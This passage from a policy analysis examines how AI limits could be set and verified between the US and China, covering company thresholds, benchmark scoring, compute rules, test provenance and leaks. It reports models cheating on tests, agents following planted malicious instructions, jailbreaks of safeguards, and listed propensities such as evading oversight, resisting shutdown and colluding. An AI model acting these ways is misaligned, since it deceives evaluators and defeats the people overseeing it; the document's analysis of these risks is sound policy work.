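No international limits are in force, so developers have written many of their own. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government. Governments at the same summit listed factors that might inform these thresholds, including a model's capabilities, propensities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* criticised the governments' statement for lacking specifics. Each company was therefore largely free to choose its own limit.

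OpenAI's rules include a "Critical" level for hacking ability. The Global Call cites them as a working example of a red line, because they require the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

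The threshold led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and restrict the release, but Astra still reached the market. Someone who understood "Critical" as a level no model should reach would say OpenAI crossed a red line. OpenAI could reply that its rules required a halt only until it had suitable safeguards. An outside evaluator could check who has access to the full version and how often the public version refuses requests. It would be harder to check whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI wrote the standard they had to meet.

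Anthropic changed one of its own limits before reaching it. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had reason to worry about stopping alone, but the change showed competitors and governments how little they could rely on the original pledge.

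A company could promise to stop training any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test, then raise the limit to 60 when its next model scores 55 and continue training. An auditor could truthfully report that the company followed its rules before and after the change. Better tests would measure the model's score more accurately, but they would not prevent the company from raising the limit.

Verification still has some value in this case, because the company has to raise the limit instead of falsely reporting a score of 45. If the company must publish the change, customers, employees and governments can object. How much this protects a rival depends on how quickly the company can act. If a large training run takes three months, a rival that gets six months' notice has time to respond before the new model exists, but one that gets a week's notice does not.

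A treaty offers more protection than rules a company sets for itself, because one party can't rewrite it alone. The United States and the Soviet Union often changed the INF Treaty's inspection rules, but they did so together. AI limits will need frequent changes too, since a threshold that seems sensible today may turn out to be based on the wrong measure. A company could get some of the same protection by giving an outside body a veto over any change that loosened its rules, while remaining free to tighten them.

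Anthropic's new condition also creates a different use for verification. Whether the company has a significant lead depends on what its competitors have built, much of which is secret. If competitors could prove how advanced their systems were without revealing how they built them, Anthropic would have better grounds for deciding whether its lead was large enough to pause, though it would still decide for itself what counts as "significant".

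### When the scoring decides

Even when the limit and the test are fixed, whether a model crosses the limit can depend on how evaluators score the results. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. If a rule required a licence for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on the lowest figure and need a licence on the other two.

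A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Its measured success rate depends on how evaluators count these attempts. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50 per cent (40 out of 80) if they leave those attempts out, and 60 per cent if they count cheating as success.

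A gap of 20 percentage points in the success rate can greatly change the estimated time horizon. If the success rate falls by five points each time the tasks double in length, a 20-point gap equals four doublings, so the highest estimate of the horizon is 16 times the lowest. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times its lowest.

Each way of counting cheating attempts can be justified. A customer who wants working software has no use for a model that fooled the scorer, so cheating should count as failure. A regulator may worry that the model could have done the task honestly but found cheating easier. Counting those attempts as failures would then understate its ability, and leaving them out would be fairer. Counting them as successes gives the most cautious limit, but it treats skill at fooling a scorer as proof of skill at everything else. METR did not consider its June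 figures robust, and has said that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A licence rule set at 40 hours would therefore depend on a measurement that the test can't reliably provide.

Governments could reduce disputes by agreeing on how to score a test before anyone runs it. They would still need a referee, because a new model may pass in a way the scoring rules don't cover. If the developer's government appointed the referee, a rival government would have good reason to doubt a ruling that the model was below the limit.

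### Counting computation instead

A compute threshold avoids most of these disputes because a verifier can count chips and hours without judging what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and so imposes extra duties on its provider.

An inspector can estimate how long a cluster would need to perform 10²⁵ operations. If it has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If power readings and chip logs show that the cluster was free for only ten days, it can't have completed a run of that size at that speed.

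Counting operations still requires defining which ones count. The main stage of training takes roughly six operations per weight per token of text, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 13 trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose the developer then uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, and an older model used another 10²⁴ to write some of the training text. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁴ without the older model's work and 10.5 × 10²⁴ with it, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on whether that work counts. The parties can settle this with a written accounting rule, which is easier than agreeing on what counts as self-copying.

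The larger problem is that the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be much more useful to terrorists than a large one that is good at translation. A model distilled from a larger one could also stay below the computation limit.

Compute thresholds therefore work better for choosing which models to test than for deciding which models to ban. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. Evaluators then examine 20 models instead of 100, and the 12 harmless ones among them are delayed but stay legal. The threshold misses two dangerous models, so governments also need a way to require tests of smaller models when there is reason for concern. The EU law allows for both kinds of error. The European Commission can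 designate a model below the threshold for extra duties, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model doesn't deserve them.

The threshold would also have to fall as better algorithms produced the same abilities with less computation, which raises the question of who may change it. Two governments could agree that it will halve every year unless both decide otherwise, or that it will stay where it is unless both decide to lower it. If they later disagree, the government that prefers the default can get it by refusing to negotiate.

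## Where the test data come from

Whatever limits two governments agree on, a model's compliance will often depend on its score on a particular set of questions. With an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, evaluators can already produce a certificate showing that model M, identified by its hash, scored *s* on test set T, also identified by its hash. Suppose M scored 35 per cent on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the limit is 50 per cent. A government that trusts the certificate knows that nobody swapped the model, edited the questions or changed the score.

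The government still doesn't know whether T measures the danger. The cryptography would work just as well if T's questions had nothing to do with weapons. Even with relevant questions, a model might do badly on textbook questions about viruses but be good at explaining why an experiment failed, which could help a terrorist more. The government also doesn't know whether it would have chosen T itself, or whether the developer had seen T and trained M to fail it. These doubts concern the *provenance* of the test data: who made them, from what sources, with whose money, and who has seen them. Dong expects the origins of test data to stay contentious however good the checks become, and the tests that the two governments have written so far support her view.

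### American questions about Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

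Several of the results would worry any government. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in ordinary tasks, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on leading American models. When evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

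CAISI also asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which they answered in their own words, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

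It is hard to write an answer key for questions like these that both governments would accept. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes how the State and Commerce Departments had graded Chinese models on similar lists of questions. Officials scored whether a model engaged with a question and how closely its answer matched Beijing's position. They counted support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea as a match, while a Chinese official would mark that answer correct.

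The language of the questions also affects the results. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Weighting the two languages equally would give an overall score of 16.5 per cent, while giving Chinese nine-tenths of the weight would give about 24 per cent. CAISI had also enlarged its question set by then, and warned readers not to compare these scores with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

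A private company, Vals AI, ran its own version of this test in 2026. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports mixed results. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. The scoring rule counts a response as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This wording at least makes clear whose perspective decides the score. CAISI's phrase "inaccurate and misleading" lets readers assume that everyone would agree on what is misleading.

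CAISI included the political questions because Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The finding about hijacked agents may be accurate, but that announcement gives a Chinese official reason to doubt it.

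The contents of American tests can also change with politics in Washington. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing results on political content. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 13 August 2026 whether CAISI would test for propaganda again. He also complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one after four days. A treaty that relied on CAISI's tests would need a rule to stop the next director from adding or dropping questions without others' approval.

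### China's question banks

China's official tests for generative AI are based on a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard tells developers and assessors what kinds of test questions to write, how many to write, and what counts as a pass, but it does not supply the questions.

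Assessors need at least 2,000 questions to test whether a model's answers contain any of 31 risks. The first eight, which come under "socialist core values", include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. They also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

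| | CAISI's political questions | China's question banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | A US government agency | Developers or outside assessors, following a national standard |
| Number | 190 in 2025, more later | At least 3,000 across three banks |
| What counts against a model | Repeating party talking points | Any of 31 risks, including harm to the national image |
| Pass mark | None, only a score | At least 90% of sampled answers free of the risks, at least 95% of forbidden questions refused, and no more than 5% of permitted questions refused |

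A frank answer about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square would help a model on the American test and could count against it on the Chinese one. A developer can't avoid this conflict by making its model refuse every question about China, because the Chinese test also includes a bank of questions the model should answer. Those questions must cover the country's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than one in 20.

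Companies that must pass these tests, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's cloud company, helped to write the standard. So did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and Tsinghua University, where Dong works. The standard is therefore open to much the same complaint that she makes about American institutions writing standards for American products. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

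Two features would make these banks unsuitable for an international agreement even if both governments liked the questions. First, the pass mark is 90 per cent, so a model that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions passes. That may be tolerable for rude remarks about a region but not for instructions on spreading a disease. Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is not specifically listed among the 31 risks, though an assessor might include it under national security. Second, the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible for improving a product, but if the developer reuses the same questions, the second score measures how well the model learned them rather than how it behaves in general.

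Neither government needs to include its political questions in an agreement about dangerous AI, and dropping them would remove the most obvious source of disagreement. However, people also write the technical tests, so the governments could still disagree about those.

### An eight-month gap or a two-month one

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both may have reported their scores accurately, because they used different tests.

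Six of CAISI's nine benchmarks also appear in DeepSeek's report. The other three are a hacking test, a test of translating software into another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles. The averages below come from CAISI's published scores, though CAISI had to estimate V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
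| Hacking, software translation and abstract puzzles | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| The other six (science, mathematics and one coding test) | 92% | 88% | 4 |

CAISI gives each model a single score by assuming that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

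That gap depends on CAISI's choice to give hacking, coding, science, puzzles and mathematics equal weight. The two models are nearly level in mathematics and far apart in hacking, so giving mathematics more weight would shrink the gap. The suite also includes a science test written by OpenAI, the company that makes GPT-5.5.

An American might explain the table by saying that DeepSeek prepared V4 for well-known tests, and that the unfamiliar ones show its real level. A Chinese critic might reply that CAISI picked tasks that suit American models. CAISI says it committed to the suite before it saw any results. That answers the charge that it chose the tests to make V4 look weak, but not the charge that Americans tend to write tests that American models do well on. A hidden test written in Shanghai would help show who is right. If V4 also fell far behind on that test, preparation would be the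 better explanation, but if it caught up, who wrote the tests would seem to matter more.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about who paid for a test and who kept a copy concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the test so that models could not have found the answers online. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models.

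On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the funding when they wrote their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised verbally not to train on them.

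Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10 per cent, but there were innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's own score. OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer or used a different selection of problems, and the version it released was not the one it had tested in December.

Epoch also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could compare a model's scores on those and on the rest. A sample of 50 can reveal a large difference. If a model scored 25 per cent on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 10 per cent on the others, the gap would be unlikely to be due to luck. A fall from 25 to 20 per cent would prove very little, because a score of about 25 per cent on 50 problems has a margin of error of 12 points either way.

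A certificate for o3's December score would not have prevented this dispute, since the model and the problems were what OpenAI said they were. An early statement of who had paid for the test and who held the answers would have helped much more. Such a statement takes almost no effort to make, so governments could require one for any test used in an agreement.

In a weapons test, the developer would want a low score, so it could use access to the questions to train its model to fail them. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of dangerous tasks and its developer has copies of 60 of the 100 tasks in the test. If the developer trains it to fail those 60, the model solves 28 of the other 40 and scores 28 per cent overall, well below a limit of 50 per cent. That score would look reassuring to an evaluator who didn't know which tasks had leaked. An evaluator who did know would notice that the model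 had solved none of the leaked tasks and 70 per cent of the rest.

### Leaked questions and wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can fail without anyone intending it. It contains 500 real faults in published software. A model tries to repair each one, and automatic checks test whether the repair works. The name includes "Verified" because software developers hired by OpenAI screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

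In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

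The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models struggled with them. It amounts to at least 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full set, which is still enough to change a ranking. Two months after the audit, CAISI used SWE-bench Verified as one of its two coding tests for DeepSeek V4 and gave it a tenth of the weight in the overall comparison. V4 scored 74 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent, a difference of 35 problems.

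Leaks and faulty checks make each other worse. If a check accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that has memorized that repair passes, while a model that writes a better one fails.

FrontierMath needed a bigger correction. Epoch AI published a second version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The hardest group shrank from 50 problems to 43. The problems were original, unpublished and written by experts, but these precautions were not enough to keep errors out. Secrecy may have made the errors harder to find, because fewer people could try the problems and report mistakes.

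Errors like these could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose 42 per cent of the tasks in a weapons test contain mistakes that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A model that could solve 80 per cent of the tasks would score only about 46 per cent and stay under a limit of 50 per cent. The certificate would still be valid, because it would accurately record the model's score on a faulty test.

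Epoch could correct its own benchmark when it wanted to. Under a treaty, a correction could turn a pass into a fail for one country's most valuable product, giving that country a reason to deny that the question was wrong. The parties could reduce this temptation by agreeing on a procedure before testing begins. For example, two mathematicians or biologists from each side might have to confirm an error without knowing which models it affects, and evaluators would then rescore every earlier model.

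### Questions that one side may not read

Test authors may have to keep questions about weapons secret even from the other government, because the questions themselves are dangerous. If evaluators ask a model how to overcome a particular obstacle in growing a pathogen, a reader learns from the question which obstacle matters and from the marking scheme how to overcome it, so a collection of 100 good questions could serve as a study guide.

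Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Under American law, information about their design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A company can't easily judge answers about nuclear weapons alone, so the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear knowledge since 2024. An American official who gave the same questions to a Chinese evaluator could go to prison. Hacking tests have a similar problem, because the other side would learn about any unknown vulnerability in widely used software that a task was based on.

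An alternative is a test with milder questions that everyone may read. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. They removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that a weapon-maker would need along the way. Both sides could inspect such a test and argue about it. But it measures the danger only indirectly, and because the questions are public, a developer can train its model to do badly on them.

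If the real questions must stay secret, one government has to accept the result of a test it can't read. It can still learn something about the test by choosing which models take it. Suppose Beijing trains two versions of a model, leaving research on pathogens out of one version's training data, and submits both to a secret American biology test. If that version scores 15 per cent and the other scores 45, the test responds to knowledge of pathogens, as it should. Beijing has good reason to object if both score 45 per cent.

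This check would miss subtler faults. Scores could rise with knowledge of biology even if the test included tasks on which Chinese models do better for some unrelated reason, such as being trained on more manuals for Chinese equipment. Each trial would also reveal a little more about what the secret questions cover, so the parties would have to limit how many models each side may submit. A developer that failed could not show that a particular question was wrong, though the experience with FrontierMath suggests that some would be.

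A small panel could check the test questions better than either government alone. Each side might nominate a few biologists to read the other's questions in a guarded room, take no notes away, and certify that the questions were relevant and correctly marked. This is more realistic for biology and hacking than for nuclear design. Washington would have to let a few Chinese scientists see what worries American biologists most, and it would probably agree only if China already knew most of it.

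A model's developer could also learn the test questions, because evaluators who test the model through the developer's service send the questions to its machines. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 by running the model itself, which it could do because the weights were public. Evaluators would need an enclave, as in AVERI's trial with Google, to protect questions put to a closed American model. Otherwise Chinese test authors would have to reveal their questions to American companies, while American authors could keep theirs from the Chinese companies that publish their weights.

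### Writing and sealing tests together

Governments have some experience building tests together. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not include China.

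In the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts about a supplied text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a second exercise, which was closer to what rivals would need. Institutes tested two public models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards.

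The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared the AI systems that helped mark the answers with human markers, and found that the systems' reliability varied in the same way. They concluded that translators had to adapt prompts to each culture and that human markers needed clearer instructions. A third exercise tested agents, and again aimed to find problems with the methods rather than rank models.

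These joint exercises are useful evidence that institutes from different countries can write and mark tests together, and that a test written in one language doesn't simply carry over to another. They are weak evidence about whether rivals could work together this way, because most of the members are friendly governments, the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, and no company lost the right to sell a product over a result.

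Friendly governments have also tested a Chinese model together. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the hacking ability of Moonshot's newest model. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Because UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models, Moonshot can't repeat the comparison.

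The result looks like an American success when the test is used to compare ability. Under a treaty that banned models scoring above 50 per cent on the same test, Kimi K3 would have complied and a typical American model in the comparison would not have. Governments that praise a test as a measure of strength may object to it when the same score can keep their own companies' models off the market, so they should agree on the tests before they know whose models will fail.

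Hashes can help to enforce that order. Suppose each side has to contribute 100 hidden tasks. They could proceed as follows:

1. Each side writes 200 tasks and publishes a separate hash of each. It adds a long string of random characters to every task first, so that nobody can find a task by guessing its wording and comparing hashes.
2. The developer publishes the hash of the model that evaluators will test.
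3. Each side chooses 100 of the other's tasks at random, reads them and checks them against the hashes. Evaluators don't use these tasks.
4. If neither side objects, evaluators run the model on the 100 tasks that nobody on the other side has read.

The test writers can't add tasks aimed at a weakness they later find in the model, and the developer can't retrain the model after its representatives have seen half the tasks. Readers have to take CAISI's word that it fixed its benchmark suite in advance. If CAISI had published a hash of the list beforehand, DeepSeek could have checked that claim.

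Reading half the tasks protects well against widespread bias. If an author slips five unfair tasks into the 200, there is a 97 per cent chance that the other side will read at least one. If there are 20, the chance of reading none is less than one in a million. One or two might go unnoticed, but they would barely change a score out of 100. The method depends on readers recognising unfair tasks, and it can't be used for tasks too dangerous to show them. A hash also can't prove that nobody leaked the unread half to a favoured developer.

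### Two sets of tasks and one limit

Even if both sides write their tests carefully and honestly, the results may conflict. Suppose the United States and China each contribute 100 tasks that measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. They agree that a model must not score above 50 per cent. A new model scores 20 per cent on one set and 60 per cent on the other.

The difference is too large to be chance, since with 100 tasks the margin of error is about 8 points for a score of 20 per cent and about 10 points for a score of 60 per cent. The two sets of tasks must differ in difficulty or subject. Perhaps one covers laboratory work and the other covers planning and buying materials. Both may measure real dangers, so discarding the worse test would not settle the matter.

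| Rule for combining the scores | Result | Verdict | How an author could exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 40% | Passes | Protect its own models by writing tasks that no model can do |
| Either set can veto the model | Above 50% on one set | Fails | Block the other side's models by writing easy tasks |
| Ban the model only if it exceeds the limit on both sets | Above 50% on one set only | Passes | Protect its own models, as with the average |

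With this limit, averaging the scores from the two sides' tasks lets each government protect all its own models. If a government writes 100 impossible tasks, every model scores zero on them, so even a model that solved all of the other side's tasks would average 50 per cent, which is not above the limit. Under a veto, a government could instead stop every model its rival built by writing 100 tasks as easy as a school quiz, although its own models would be stopped too unless it had trained them to do badly on those tasks.

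The number of tasks each party contributes can also decide the outcome. If the parties pool their tasks and the one whose set produced the higher score contributes 400 instead of 100, the model solves 240 of those 400 and 20 of the other party's 100. Its total is 260 out of 500, or 52 per cent, so it fails.

Choosing among these rules is a political decision about which mistake is worse. A government that fears a disaster more than a delay will want the veto, under which one sign of danger is enough, while a government whose companies have the most to sell will prefer the average. The two governments might use different rules for different dangers, with a veto for biological weapons, which neither wants terrorists to have, and an average for hacking, where both have military uses in mind.

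The governments could make the choice easier by measuring both sets against a reference model that they agree is only just acceptable. If the reference model scores 25 per cent on the first set and 65 per cent on the second, the second set is easier. The new model, with 20 and 60 per cent, is below the reference on both and passes under every rule in the table. If the reference model scores 15 and 55 per cent, the new model is above it on both and fails under every rule. Impossible and trivial tasks would also be easy to spot, because the reference model would score close to zero or 100 per cent on them. The governments would still have to agree on the reference model, but they could do so by examining how it behaves in use, without first agreeing on whose questions are better.

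## Which capabilities and propensities to restrain

A reference model can help two governments compare their tests for a danger, but they still have to decide which dangers to test for and whether to limit what a model can do or what it tends to do. The United States and China might both fear AI hacking, for example, and still disagree over whether to ban every model that can hack a power company or only models that do so without being told to.

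### The European lists

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies. This part lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that companies should consider when they look for serious risks. The table groups them by the kind of problem they might cause.

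| | Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to people** | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious violations of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception | Using its abilities in harmful ways; disregard for the law; conflict with human values |
| **Acting outside human control** | Working autonomously; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it | Departing from what people intended; seeking power or resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems |
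| **General skills and faults** | Learning new tasks; long-term planning; handling images, sound and video; using tools; controlling physical systems | Inventing facts or obscuring sources; discrimination; unreliable work; poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems |

The Code doesn't ban anything on these lists. Customers pay for many of the capabilities, and a model that couldn't plan or use tools would be little help in an office. Some dangers, such as deception, appear as both a capability and a propensity. Dong wants evaluators to test for the capability, but a negotiator might care more about whether a model deceives people without being asked to.

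The Code also names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. A capability limit suits weapons and cyberattacks, because the main worry is that someone will misuse the model's skill. Loss of control depends on both skill and tendency. For example, shutdown resistance is mainly a danger in a model that both tends to try it and has the skill to succeed.

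### What Washington and Beijing fear

American policy concentrates on what an enemy could do with a powerful model. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The secret test in the June 2026 executive order measures hacking ability. In the plan, officials also called for research on controlling AI systems, but they have not used the risk of losing control to decide which models need special treatment.

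China's priorities appear most clearly in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the framework on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that failures online can increasingly cause physical harm. It also raises the question of whether self-improving AI systems will develop in ways that people can't foresee or control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the framework recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. These dangers overlap with the European lists.

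The framework isn't law, but regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies, says Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He says this version focuses more on agents because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

China's AI rules used to focus on systems' answers, as its question banks on socialist values show. The Korea Times reports that Concordia AI found the rise of agents has shifted concern from what systems can say to what they can do. A May 2026 policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

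The older concern about what AI says persists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes Chinese agencies' reactions to OpenClaw, a popular agent. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick it into leaking data, while the Ministry of State Security warned that it could spread misinformation. An agent that can open accounts and post on them worries censors because of both what it says and what it does. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that guidelines TC260 published in May 2026 also warn against "information cocoons" and excessive dependence on AI. Lonergan observes that China considers AI a risk to the party's rule as well as to international security.

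The phrase "human control" is ambiguous. Xi used it in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and prevent malicious use, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. It adds that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

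If an agent helps a user in Shanghai organise an illegal protest, a Chinese official might consider it out of control even though it is doing what its user wants. If an agent deletes a bank's records against its operator's orders, both governments would call that a loss of control. An agreement could cover the second kind of case and leave out the first.

| Danger | American attention | Chinese attention |
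|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A hacking test decides which models the June 2026 order covers | Framework 3.0 warns of automated attacks |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The AI Action Plan tells agencies to evaluate models for them | A government paper on arms control warns about AI and dual-use chemicals |
| Loss of control | The AI Action Plan calls for research | Framework 3.0 makes preventing it a principle, and an agent standard is in preparation |
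| Political content | CAISI has tested Chinese models for party talking points | Developers must test for content that harms socialist values or the national image |

The overlap covers the first three rows. The arms control paper, as quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, describes the chemical risks as "increasingly prominent". *AI Safety in China* also reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse's organisation promotes cooperation, so he has a reason to stress agreement, but the official documents mostly support him.

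### What a limit costs the leader and the follower

A limit can be more attractive to one side than the other even when both agree on the danger. Suppose a treaty banned models that score above 50 on a hacking test, when the leading country has a model that scores 70 and its rival's best scores 40. The leader would have to withdraw a model it already uses and sells. The rival would lose nothing immediately, but it would give up the chance to catch up.

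The follower would also be in a worse position if the agreement collapsed. The leader could secretly keep a copy of the banned model's weights and have the model running again within hours, while the follower might need a year to train its first model of that kind. Inspectors could confirm that no declared machine was running the banned model, but they couldn't prove that nobody had a copy hidden on a disk. The follower therefore has reason to prefer a limit set before the leader has built anything that crosses it.

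When American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily described their calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

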